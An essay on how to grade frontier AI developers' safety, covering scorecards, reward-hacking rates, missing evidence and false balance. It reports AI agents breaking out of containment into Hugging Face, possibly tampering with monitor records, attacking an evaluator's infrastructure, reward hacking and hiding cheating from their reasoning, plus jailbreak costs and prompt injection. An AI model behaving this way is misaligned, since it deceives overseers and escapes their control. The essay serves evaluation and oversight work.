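A suspicious minor failure should lead to further investigation, and its grade should change only if the investigation finds something worse. The PCAOB does not require auditors to search for flaws less severe than a material weakness, but they must tell managers in writing about any they find. They must not report that they found no such flaws, because they did not do the work needed to find them all.

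## Combining many findings into one overall judgment

After an assessor has graded every finding, most readers will still ask how safe the developer is overall. To answer, the assessor has to combine findings about very different things, such as a break-in by AI agents and an incomplete whistleblowing policy. The rule for combining them can change which developer ranks higher, even when nobody disputes the findings.

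### How the main scorecards calculate grades

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, from A+ to F, against an absolute standard. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

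| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

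The numbers are US grade points, from 4 for an A down to 0 for an F. Anthropic fell just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. OpenAI fell just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one passage of the report gives it a C+. Of the other four companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only the published frameworks in which companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 per cent on one it meets to the highest possible standard. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company, and these four dimensions have equal weight. Anthropic came first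 with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, so individual scores may have changed.

AI Lab Watch was mostly the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who stopped maintaining it in September 2025. He listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and scored each company on public evidence that it was taking them. He then weighted the scores by how much each action mattered and how much the evidence revealed, and published the totals as percentages. Stein-Perlman (2025) called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed his words more than his numbers. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers if he doubted them, Stein-Perlman (2025) replied in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*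 that they conveyed real information and were much better than nothing.

The scorecards sometimes rank companies differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project measured. Meta's framework explained more clearly how a catastrophe might happen and how the company would monitor released models, whereas Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other scorecards also counted safety research and documentation about particular models, which SaferAI left out. Both rankings could be accurate, but neither simply ranks the companies by safety.

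### What an average can hide

Suppose an assessor scores two developers in five categories, from 0 for a grave failure to 4 for excellent work. Developer A scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0. Developer B scores 3 in every category.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: add the scores and divide by five | 3.2 | 3.0 | A |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 0 | 3.0 | B |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the fifth root | 0 | 3.0 | B |
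| Floor rule: use the mean, but cap it at 1 after a grave failure | 1.0 | 3.0 | B |

Developer A ranks higher only when the scores are averaged. If A's score of zero means that its agents can switch off the company's monitoring, few readers would call A the safer developer, however good its documentation.

Real scorecards can dilute a grave failure much further. In 2026 the AI Safety Index added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies responded to them. It is one of nine indicators in one of six domains. If an expert weighted all nine equally, moving a company from an A to an F on incidents would lower its overall score by about 0.07 points, or a quarter of the distance between a C+ and a C.

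The experts do not have to weight indicators equally, and some probably didn't. Reviewers of xAI's record on current harms cited reports that its model Grok had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale, and xAI got an F in that domain. Discretion like this can work as an informal minimum standard, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell when an expert has decided that one failure outweighs everything else.

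The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face hack and before Anthropic disclosed the Claude break-ins. Anyone who quotes OpenAI's C or Anthropic's C+ in December is therefore using a grade that reflects neither event.

### When each rule is right

A mean works well when several scores measure roughly the same thing with some error. If five tests are designed to measure how honest a model is in conversation, their average will usually be closer to the truth than any one of them. A mean also makes sense when strength in one category makes up for weakness in another, which researchers who study composite indicators call compensability. A fast emergency response can partly make up for weak prevention, but publishing a model's instructions does nothing to repair a broken monitor.

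The lowest score is the right overall judgment when an attacker can choose where to strike. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of getting four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. All of FAR.AI's attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and it estimated that a general method of breaking either would cost at least $14,000. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and $24 was enough in the domain where Grok was weakest. Someone who wants help in that domain only has to spend $24, however well Grok resists in the others. Attackers can also choose between models, so the capable model with the weakest safeguards may matter more to the public than the average one.

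However, using the lowest domain score as the overall grade discards too much information. Six of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index got an F for existential safety, so all six would fail overall, and readers would not see that Meta did much better than Mistral in other domains. The lowest score also exaggerates random error. If a developer is equally good in five domains and each score contains some independent error, its lowest score will be too low by about 1.2 standard deviations of that error on average.

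Sometimes the highest score is the right one to use. SaferAI does this for some criteria that companies can meet in different ways. For example, a company that does not run rigorous evaluations itself can still get full marks if it has outsiders run them.

A geometric mean lies between the arithmetic mean and the minimum, and penalises uneven performance without ignoring the stronger scores. The United Nations adopted it for its Human Development Index in 2010, so that high incomes could no longer fully make up for poor schooling or short lives. The geometric mean works best on scales with a meaningful zero. If the assessor in the example had scored the same performance from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, developer A's geometric mean would be 3.6 instead of 0.

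The choice of rule for combining scores would change the winner in SaferAI's ratings. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent in the four dimensions, and OpenAI scored 32, 28, 38 and 35. Anthropic leads by one point on the mean, but OpenAI leads on the geometric mean, by 33.0 to 32.4, and on the minimum, by 28 to 21. A reader told only that Anthropic came first would not know how much this depends on letting its strong governance make up for its weaker risk analysis.

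Car safety ratings show how to combine an average with a minimum. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe, has required a minimum score in each category for each star rating, so a car that protects its passengers very well cannot earn five stars if it is too dangerous to pedestrians. Better scores still count above the minimums.

A floor rule is the best default for frontier developers because a grave failure can cause harm that no amount of good work elsewhere would undo, and the overall grade should reflect that. An average handles most differences between developers reasonably well, since those are matters of degree.

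### Designing a floor rule

Euro NCAP can apply its minimums to category scores because it crashes the cars itself and has a result for each one. An AI developer may score badly in a category just because it has published little. The cap on a developer's overall rating should therefore depend on a specific grave failure, judged on its own evidence, rather than on a low category score.

The overall grade then depends heavily on where graders draw the line between grave and significant failures. If they called OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July grave and the recklessness of Claude Mythos 5 significant, the cap would apply to OpenAI but not to Anthropic. Careful graders could reverse either rating, which might reverse the two companies' ranking. When graders disagree about a failure this important, they should publish the overall grade both with and without the cap.

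The assessor also has to decide when to lift the cap, because under a permanent cap repairs would not improve the developer's overall grade. A developer's announcement that it has fixed the problem is not enough, since the developer may be mistaken. OpenAI thought it had fixed its agents' access to Artifactory three days before the agents found another way to communicate. A sensible condition would be that someone outside the company has tested the repair, including against variations on the original failure. Publishing category scores alongside the capped grade also rewards improvements in other areas.

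A more serious difficulty is that floor rules can penalize developers for finding their own failures. Anthropic discovered the Claude break-ins by searching its records. A developer that had never searched might have had similar incidents, but it would have nothing to report and its grade would not be capped. The assessor should therefore state how thoroughly each developer's records have been searched. If nobody has searched them for grave failures, the overall grade should be "not rated", or at least carry a prominent warning.

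### What a cheating rate measures

Some assessors publish rates instead of grades, which avoids arguments about weights but raises other problems. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models by attacking them, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

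Gray Swan pays for its public tests, controls what it publishes and has a conflict-of-interest policy. But it sells security services to leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Readers should know this when an OpenAI model ranks first. There is no sign that Gray Swan favoured its partners. NVIDIA, which helped develop 12 of the benchmarks, did very badly on two of the others. Gray Swan also lets others examine and cite its data, which makes any bias easier to find.

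The larger problem is that a cheating rate gives every incident the same weight, whether a model looked up a solution online or attacked a system outside the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's testers at AISI, describes both, as well as models that probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer. In one task that was accidentally impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

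Suppose model X cheats in 4 per cent of runs, always by looking up an answer, and model Y cheats in only 0.8 per cent, but one in four of its cheats is an attack on an outside system. Over 10,000 runs, X cheats 400 times and Y 80 times, including 20 attacks. If an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a looked-up answer, Y does about 50 times as much harm as X, though it cheats a fifth as often. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but a grader who treats the two kinds of cheating alike is in effect setting it to 1.

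An average across scenarios can hide whether cheating is concentrated in a few of them. With 25 equally weighted scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others has the same 4 per cent rate as a model that cheats 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. The developer might fix the first problem by finding out what is special about that scenario, but the second model's cheating would be harder to predict. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from Gray Swan's headline rates, so they need the results for each scenario.

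Low cheating rates can also be less reassuring than they look. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats at 0.8 per cent of its opportunities, and each is independent, it has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is about 98 per cent. AISI points out that more capable models could also do more damage each time, so the danger can grow even if the rate stays the same.

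Measured rates also depend on what the assessor can detect. AISI treats its measured rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cheating. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, similarly warns that its figures reflect what its transcript-analysis tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A model could therefore appear more honest than another because it hides its cheating better.

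Minor cheating may be some evidence that a model will cheat in more harmful ways. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained OpenAI models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 per cent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made the cheating spread more easily than it would in ordinary use. The experiment supports treating a high rate of minor cheating as a reason to test for serious cheating, but it does not show that the rate itself measures serious risk.

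A tracker could publish three findings for each model: how often it cheated, how often it did something significant or grave, and the worst thing it did. It should avoid merging different models or tests into one score for the developer. On prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts only 2.3 per cent of the time. Google had the best model on this test and the worst on another, and an average of the two would not describe either model.

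### Scoring what a developer withholds

Assessors who rely on public evidence have to decide how to score a company when that evidence is missing. SaferAI scores a criterion at 0 per cent if the framework does not mention it. Stelling and colleagues defend this by arguing that their criteria cover practices that companies ought to document publicly. They acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices could score below one with weaker practices that are better described. This is acceptable because SaferAI is grading documents, and a missing commitment is a defect in a document.

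AI Lab Watch's rating of Google's security was harder to defend because it seemed to describe the company's practices. Shlegeris recalls that Google scored poorly because it disclosed little, and that some people at Google DeepMind then trusted the site less. Google has spent many years protecting large cloud services, so it would be surprising if its models were much easier to steal than those of a young company. The score may have been a fair measure of what Google had published but a poor estimate of its security. In a later copy of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman gave two companies 3 and 5 per cent for security and five others zero. Scores this close together do little to show which company's models would be easiest to steal.

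The alternative to scoring silence as 0 is to make a best guess. Suppose an assessor thinks that a silent developer is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 3 for security. A guess of 2 would be right on average, whereas a 0 would certainly be too low. But a developer that knows it deserves a 1 could then gain a point by saying nothing.

A good guesser would take this into account. Developers that deserve a 3 have a reason to prove it, and once they do, those that remain silent are more likely to deserve a 1, so the assessor should lower the guess for them. If nothing discouraged developers from proving their quality, nearly all the good ones would do so, and silence would be almost as damaging as admitting to poor quality. Scoring silent developers by the best guess would then encourage disclosure nearly as much as automatically giving them a zero.

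A detailed account of a company's defences could help thieves, so a strong developer may have a good reason to keep quiet about its security. Silence is much more suspicious when the information would be easy and safe to release, such as the number of serious incidents in the past year or whether any outsider has tested the company's defences.

The Future of Life Institute mostly avoids the problem of missing evidence by leaving out practices that it cannot compare. For example, its Index doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it. This is fair to companies that disclose little, but it means the grade largely omits the risk of a dangerous model being stolen. Missing evidence still affects other domains. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate, while others, looking at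 the same lack of evidence, noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. The institute also counts answering its own survey as one of the 37 indicators, which is a modest and visible way to reward disclosure.

An assessor should publish one score for what the developer has demonstrated and another for the assessor's best estimate of its actual practice, with a range. For example, Google might get a 1 for demonstrated security and a 3 for estimated security, with a range from 2 to 4. A campaigner could use the first score to press Google for more information, and a government worried about theft could use the second. The overall verdict should use the estimate, because readers want to know how dangerous the developer is, and the range should show how much the missing information could change that verdict.

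### How confident a verdict can be

A grade and the assessor's confidence in it are separate pieces of information. A C based on months of access deserves more confidence than a C based on a few web pages, so the assessor should report the range of grades the evidence allows.

Overall scores often look more precise than they are. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gives Z.ai 0.88 points and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If one of five experts grading a domain raised Alibaba Cloud's grade by a single step, such as from a D to a D+, its overall score would rise by about 0.01, which could erase the difference between the two companies. Publishing the spread of the experts' grades would help readers see which differences matter, and the institute could do this without naming who gave which grade.

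Assessors can also recalculate a verdict with other reasonable weights and rules. With the AI Safety Index's published letter grades, giving existential safety half of the total weight would lower Anthropic's score by about half a point but leave the top three companies in the same order. The order is therefore more reliable than Anthropic's exact grade. In SaferAI's ratings, changing a rule reverses the top two companies, so it would be safer to call them tied.

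Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share material. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research. An error in either source could appear in two scorecards. Reviewers may also share assumptions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute that publishes the index has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, since customers can add the safety controls they need. This doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, but an assessor could test the objection by removing the indicators that depend on keeping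 weights private and checking whether the grade changes.

Assessors need to be most careful about verdicts on alignment, where people often draw strong conclusions from limited tests. Stein-Perlman titled a June 2025 post on his *AI Lab Watch* blog "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". Mallen's warning about extending results beyond the settings tested also applies here. Each conclusion in the table below is stronger than the one before it and needs more evidence.

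| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model rarely misbehaved in these tests | A monitor that catches most misbehaviour |
| It rarely misbehaves in ordinary use | Tests that resemble ordinary use, and signs that the model does not act differently when it suspects a test |
| It is unlikely to do something grave | Tests that offer realistic chances to do grave harm, with enough runs to catch rare cases |
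| The developer's models pose little risk from misalignment | Coverage of internal models, and safeguards that would hold if the earlier conclusions were wrong |

Most current tests directly support only the top row, and some don't support even that. In AISI's experiments, models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An assessor who relied on the models' answers or on their written reasoning would have missed much of the cheating.

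Sample size limits what an assessor can conclude. An assessor who sees no misbehaviour in 300 independent runs can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent rate would be excellent for spelling mistakes but alarming for attacks on strangers' computers. Reporting that "we found no serious misbehaviour in 300 runs, which rules out rates much above 1 per cent" is therefore more useful than calling the model aligned.

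### A format for the overall report

Readers who stop after the first page should still learn the most important thing, so the report should begin with the gravest finding and give the overall grade only after it. The order would be:

1. The gravest finding, in one or two sentences, with its date, its severity grade and how sure the assessor is. If there is no grave finding, the report says how thoroughly the assessor looked.
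2. The overall grade, its plausible range, the rule behind it, and what it would have been without a cap.
3. The unknowns that could change the grade, who holds the missing information, and whether the developer refused to provide it.
4. Category scores, with demonstrated and estimated scores shown separately, followed by the remaining findings in order of severity.

Here is how the first page might look for OpenAI in July 2026, using the AI Safety Index's C as the grade before any cap:

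> In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's safeguards did not stop them. The facts are well established. This was a grave failure of containment and monitoring, although a careful grader could call it significant instead. The overall grade is D because a grave failure caps it; otherwise it would be a C. It is not clear whether agents could also alter the records that OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI says they did not, but outside investigators found successful tampering in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI could settle this by letting an outsider compare those transcripts with the monitors' records. If the monitors' records were altered too, the grade should fall to an F.

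## Deciding what even-handedness requires, and when it distorts an assessment

An assessor about to publish a D for a well-known company will almost certainly hear that the report should be more even-handed. People use "even-handed" for at least three norms, and an assessor can follow any one of them without the others. The first is equal standards, which means asking every developer the same questions, applying the same thresholds and publishing whatever the results are. The second is balanced verdicts, which means giving developers similar amounts of praise and blame. The third is refusing to compare, which means writing about several developers without letting readers see which did better.

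### Three norms with one name

If a missing incident log counts against Meta, it has to count against Anthropic too, or the grade partly reflects the assessor's feelings about the two companies. But the same standard can require more of some companies than others. A rule that safeguards must match a model's abilities, for example, requires more from a company whose models can break into other people's networks than from one whose models can't.

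In practice the norm is hard to follow, because assessors rarely examine all companies equally closely. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's work alone between October 2025 and November 2026, three of OpenAI's and none of Google's, Meta's or xAI's. If each review or test had found one problem of the same size, Anthropic would have seven on record and Google none, even though METR had applied the same standard to both. METR needs a company's cooperation for most of this work, so the number of problems it publishes about a company depends partly on how often that company cooperates.

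Assessors have two reasons to report good practice wherever it exists. Praise for a safeguard that works shows other developers what to copy, and an assessor who finds nothing good in a large company may have looked only for faults. Neither reason justifies a quota of strengths to match the weaknesses. An assessor with a quota who has found four serious weaknesses will look for four strengths, and may end up praising a careless developer just for having a safety framework. The same assessor will criticise a careful developer for late paperwork, so the two verdicts will look more alike than they should.

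Buck Shlegeris argues that whether an assessment should compare developers depends on its purpose. Comparisons help an assessor who wants to press companies to behave better, but they probably hinder one who wants to use private evidence to inform people about the overall level of risk, because companies have more to lose by sharing that evidence if they will be compared. Shlegeris describes METR's Frontier Risk Report as deliberately very hard to use for comparisons.

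### METR's restraint in its 2026 pilot

In that report, on its pilot with four developers, METR is unusually frank about holding back. It wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the pilot's design, including the option of silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as how readily it contested redactions. It also disclosed that it had left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main question, and that it had tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures, and calls the pilot an excellent step towards a model that others could repeat.

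A reader commented under METR's post that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships, and that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The second point seems right, but the first simplifies what METR wrote. By its literal wording, METR dropped a claim only when it was both poorly supported and beside the point. It could have kept a poorly supported claim about something central, with a caveat, or a well-supported claim about something peripheral. Most good editors would make the same cuts, and an assessor who publishes accusations it can't defend will soon lose the trust of readers as well as companies.

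METR did not explain whether flattering claims had to pass the same test. Suppose a draft contains ten flattering and ten unflattering remarks, all weak and peripheral, and the assessor cuts eight of the unflattering ones. The published report would be biased, with ten flattering remarks and two unflattering ones, even though the assessor could defend each cut.

Weak claims can also add up. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 per cent belief that a developer has a grave failure. A piece of evidence that is only 1.5 times as likely to turn up at a developer with such a failure as at one without raises that belief to 27 per cent, which hardly seems worth a paragraph. Six such pieces, if they are independent, raise it to 74 per cent. In practice they would seldom be fully independent, since one bad manager could have caused several of them, and there is no sign that METR held a collection of evidence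 like this. Still, an assessor who judges omissions one at a time could miss their combined effect.

METR's main conclusion probably still holds. It concerned whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment and make it robust, and claims irrelevant to that question could not have changed the answer. But readers with other questions can't tell whether METR left out two claims or 20, whether most of them concerned one company, or whether they were about monitoring or something more trivial. METR could have given their number and general subjects without repeating any claim it couldn't defend. It could also have asked someone who had no part in negotiating access to check whether the omitted claims were as weak and irrelevant as METR thought.

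### What readers lose when assessors avoid comparisons

A hospital choosing between two suppliers, or an engineer choosing between two job offers, needs a ranking of developers. A legislator deciding whether all developers should have to monitor their internal agents doesn't, because the answer depends on the industry as a whole.

Leaving out names can also be unfair to the better companies. Suppose an assessor examines four developers and writes that one of them, unnamed, lets its agents switch off their own monitoring. A reader with no other information has to give each company a 25 per cent chance of being the one at fault. The reader then suspects three companies unfairly, while the fourth escapes most of the blame and has less reason to fix the problem.

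METR (2025) made a good case for publishing results that people are likely to misread. Its study found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they were allowed to use AI tools, and METR worried that putting this in the title of the main graph would lead people to conclude that AI tools were useless in general. It considered emphasising instead that the programmers had overestimated how much the tools sped them up, a finding that had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. But it decided that this would not do justice to the slowdown, which was a real, measured effect, so it kept the slowdown in the title and added as much context as would fit.

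METR gave two reasons that apply equally to comparisons between companies. First, researchers can steer readers towards the right lesson only if they are right about what it is, and METR accepted that its worldview was surely wrong in places. Second, if METR offered no short summary, people with less information would write their own. Journalists and campaigners already rank AI companies, mostly on weaker evidence than METR had from the four participants.

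Some comparisons would mislead however carefully an assessor presented them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and two people spent as long on the summer test at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, but the counts aren't comparable because the systems differed, the tests were months apart, and one team had twice as many people. An assessor can refuse to compare the counts and explain why, while still comparing the companies where the evidence is similar, such as on whether each one monitors all of its internal agents.

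METR's caution was reasonable for a first voluntary pilot. If a comparison had driven one of the four companies away, readers would have lost everything METR learned at that company, which is worth more than a ranking of the remaining three. The argument weakens once companies are used to taking part, and would mostly disappear if the law required them to.

### How a quota of praise and blame removes information

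Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer has a grave failure, and skims the assessor's report only to see whether it contains a serious-sounding criticism. If the assessor puts one point of praise and one such criticism in every report, the criticism would appear whether or not the failure exists, so the reader's estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

Now suppose the assessor criticises only where the evidence supports it, and so criticises 80 per cent of the developers with a grave failure and 10 per cent of those without. Of 100 developers, 20 have a grave failure, and the assessor criticises 16 of them, along with eight of the other 80. Since 16 of the 24 criticised developers have a grave failure, a reader who sees criticism should raise their estimate of the probability of a grave failure to about 67 per cent. If the report contains no criticism, the reader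 should lower that estimate to about 5 per cent.

The last row of the table adds a stricter assessor, who criticises only when the evidence is very solid.

| Assessor's habit | Criticises developers with a grave failure | Criticises the others | Belief after a criticism | Belief after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One praise and one criticism in every report | 100% | 100% | 20% | Never happens |
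| Criticises where the evidence calls for it | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Criticises only on very solid evidence | 60% | 2% | 88% | 9% |

A high bar therefore makes a published criticism more alarming and a clean report less reassuring. This is reasonable as long as readers know about the bar, which is why METR's disclosure was helpful. A reader who wrongly assumes that the strict assessor has the habits in the middle row will be too reassured by a clean report and not worried enough by criticism.

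Careful readers can learn something even from a report with a quota, because they will notice whether the criticism is about agents that disabled their monitors or a document that came out late. But an assessor who needs the two sides to look equal has to exaggerate the importance of the late document or play down the disabled monitors, which leaves even careful readers with less information.

### False balance in journalism

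Journalists have argued about this problem for decades, mostly over climate change. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. It coded a random sample of 636 of their 3,543 news stories by how each treated the debate over whether humans were contributing. Of the 340 relevant stories, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural changes explained everything. About 35 per cent presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists thought. Some 6 per cent emphasised doubt, and another 6 per cent left the doubters out. The study found that the newspapers treated the question with more balance than scientists did, and that the difference was statistically significant in every year from 1990 on.

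Critics later objected that the paper mixed up what science had found with what governments ought to do. Its second measure coded whether stories emphasised immediate, mandatory action or a cautious, voluntary approach, and it treated immediate action as the scientific consensus. The objection is a good one, because reasonable people who accept the same facts can disagree about a carbon tax, and a reporter should quote both sides. It doesn't affect the figures on the human contribution. AI assessors can use the same distinction by treating whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as a question of fact, though they may well need to present both sides on whether OpenAI should have paused training afterwards.

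Counting stories also can't show what readers came to believe, and critics of the paper pointed to surveys in which the American public accepted the science anyway. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the effect on readers directly. He showed people in the United States a table of how many critics had given a film good, mixed or bad reviews, and asked them to estimate its overall score out of 100. Some also saw one line from the most positive review and one from the most negative. He told them how he had picked the lines, so they knew these were extremes.

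People who saw the two lines were worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. In three versions of the study, the effect was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, and it was largest when participants had to rate each line, so could not skip it. The absolute effect was small; in the first version, for example, the average estimate for good films fell from 90.0 to 88.4. The results for accuracy were weaker, and only the first version showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

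Koehler's other experiment was closer to public debate. He gave each of 402 people one of four statements about economics, with the percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On one statement, about taxing the carbon in fuels, 93 per cent of the panel agreed and 2 per cent disagreed. When consensus was strong, adding one comment from each side made people see less agreement among the economists and made them less willing to let it guide government policy. On the statements that divided the panel, the comments made little difference. It also didn't matter whether people saw the percentages before or after the comments.

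Other results are less consistent. Koehler cites a 2004 experiment in which a dissenting expert's comment had no reliable effect, and a 2012 experiment in which opposing articles raised uncertainty about one scientific issue and lowered it about another. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and a colleague (2021) found that contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement, even when presented with the consensus view and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. In *Not every story has two sides*, Han, Snook and Day (2024) warn of the same distortion in public debate about police interrogation.

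All of these studies measured how much people thought experts agreed. Nobody seems to have tested how people read a safety report on an AI company, so the effect there could be larger or smaller. It would be surprising if there were no effect, though, because the participants in Koehler's study saw exact figures and the pair of comments still influenced them. A correct severity grade on one page of an assessment may therefore not cancel out a misleading pair of quotations on another.

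The usual remedy is to report the weight of the evidence. Earlier studies found that this reduces the distortion, though vague wording does not always remove it. NPR's ethics handbook, which Koehler quotes, tells reporters to seek the truth rather than "create the appearance of balance". In the dispute over whether anyone could have foreseen the Hugging Face hack, a report could quote California's attorney general and OpenAI in a sentence each and stop there. Readers would probably conclude that the truth lies somewhere in between. A better report would start with the warnings OpenAI's staff had received before the hack, since those do much more to settle the question.

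### What even-handedness protects

People who defend even-handedness often worry about the assessor's biases. Someone who left a company on bad terms may read every delay as a cover-up. The opposite bias is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. For example, an assessor who admires Anthropic's candour about the Claude break-ins may come to see the break-ins as less dangerous. Equal standards guard against both biases directly, because the assessor has to name the threshold and show that the evidence crosses it. Requiring a quota of praise and criticism is a poor substitute, because an assessor with a grudge can meet it by praising something trivial and attacking something important.

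Another reason for care is credibility with the developer's own staff. Shlegeris notes that when an assessor's scores look wrong to people with inside knowledge, the company can easily discredit the assessor by telling them that the assessor has no idea what is going on. Staff are an important audience because they can repair a safeguard without waiting for a regulator and can tell an outsider what a report missed. But they need a report to be accurate before they will trust it. An engineer who knows that the monitoring failed for a week will think less of an assessor who calls it "broadly effective" for the sake of balance.

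Access is harder to weigh because it can require real concessions. Suppose an assessor inside a company would discover 80 per cent of its grave failures, and one outside would discover 30 per cent and publish them all. The insider tells the public more only if it publishes more than three-eighths of what it finds, since three-eighths of 80 is 30. Private reports can also do good when the company acts on them, which favours the insider. An assessor can soften its tone, give notice of publication and leave out trivia while staying well above this threshold, but it will soon approach it if it leaves out grave failures to keep its access.

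Organisations also differ in how much they depend on developers. METR says its highest priority is the accuracy and impartiality of its assessments, and it refuses donations even from employees of frontier AI companies. Yet much of its work would be impossible without those companies' cooperation. Shlegeris says that Redwood mostly doesn't have this problem, since losing its official relationships with developers would be unpleasant but wouldn't threaten its existence. When METR and Redwood work together, Redwood staff may therefore be better placed to decide which unflattering claims to keep.

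### Pressing hardest on the developer that promises most

Some critics reject the idea that they owe developers equal attention. In *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed"), Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, explains why she attacks the company that many people concerned about AI consider the best. She argues that it is wrong to try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, unless scientists agree that it is safe and the public has consented. By that standard there are "no 'good guys' building superintelligence", and a critic has no reason to spare any developer.

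That is an equal and demanding standard, but Elmore goes further and calls Anthropic arguably the worst. She thinks its reputation for safety protects the entire industry, because many people feel unable to oppose AI companies in general if one seems responsible. She accuses it of lobbying against regulation in private while taking credit for mild support in public, and of twice dropping voluntary safety commitments because it wanted to break them. Finally, she makes the strategic argument that if campaigners brought down xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but left Anthropic alone, they would have won the race for it.

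The strategic argument is sound for someone who wants every developer to stop, but it has little force for a critic who wants developers to be more careful and might be happy to see business move to the most careful company. In the argument about reputation, Elmore assumes without testing that fewer people would support regulation if they thought well of Anthropic. This is plausible, but the opposite could also be true, because a company that warns the public about AI may make people more willing to support regulation. The charge about commitments is easier to check. Anthropic did change a 2023 promise without fully keeping it, though this doesn't prove that it made the change to break the promise.

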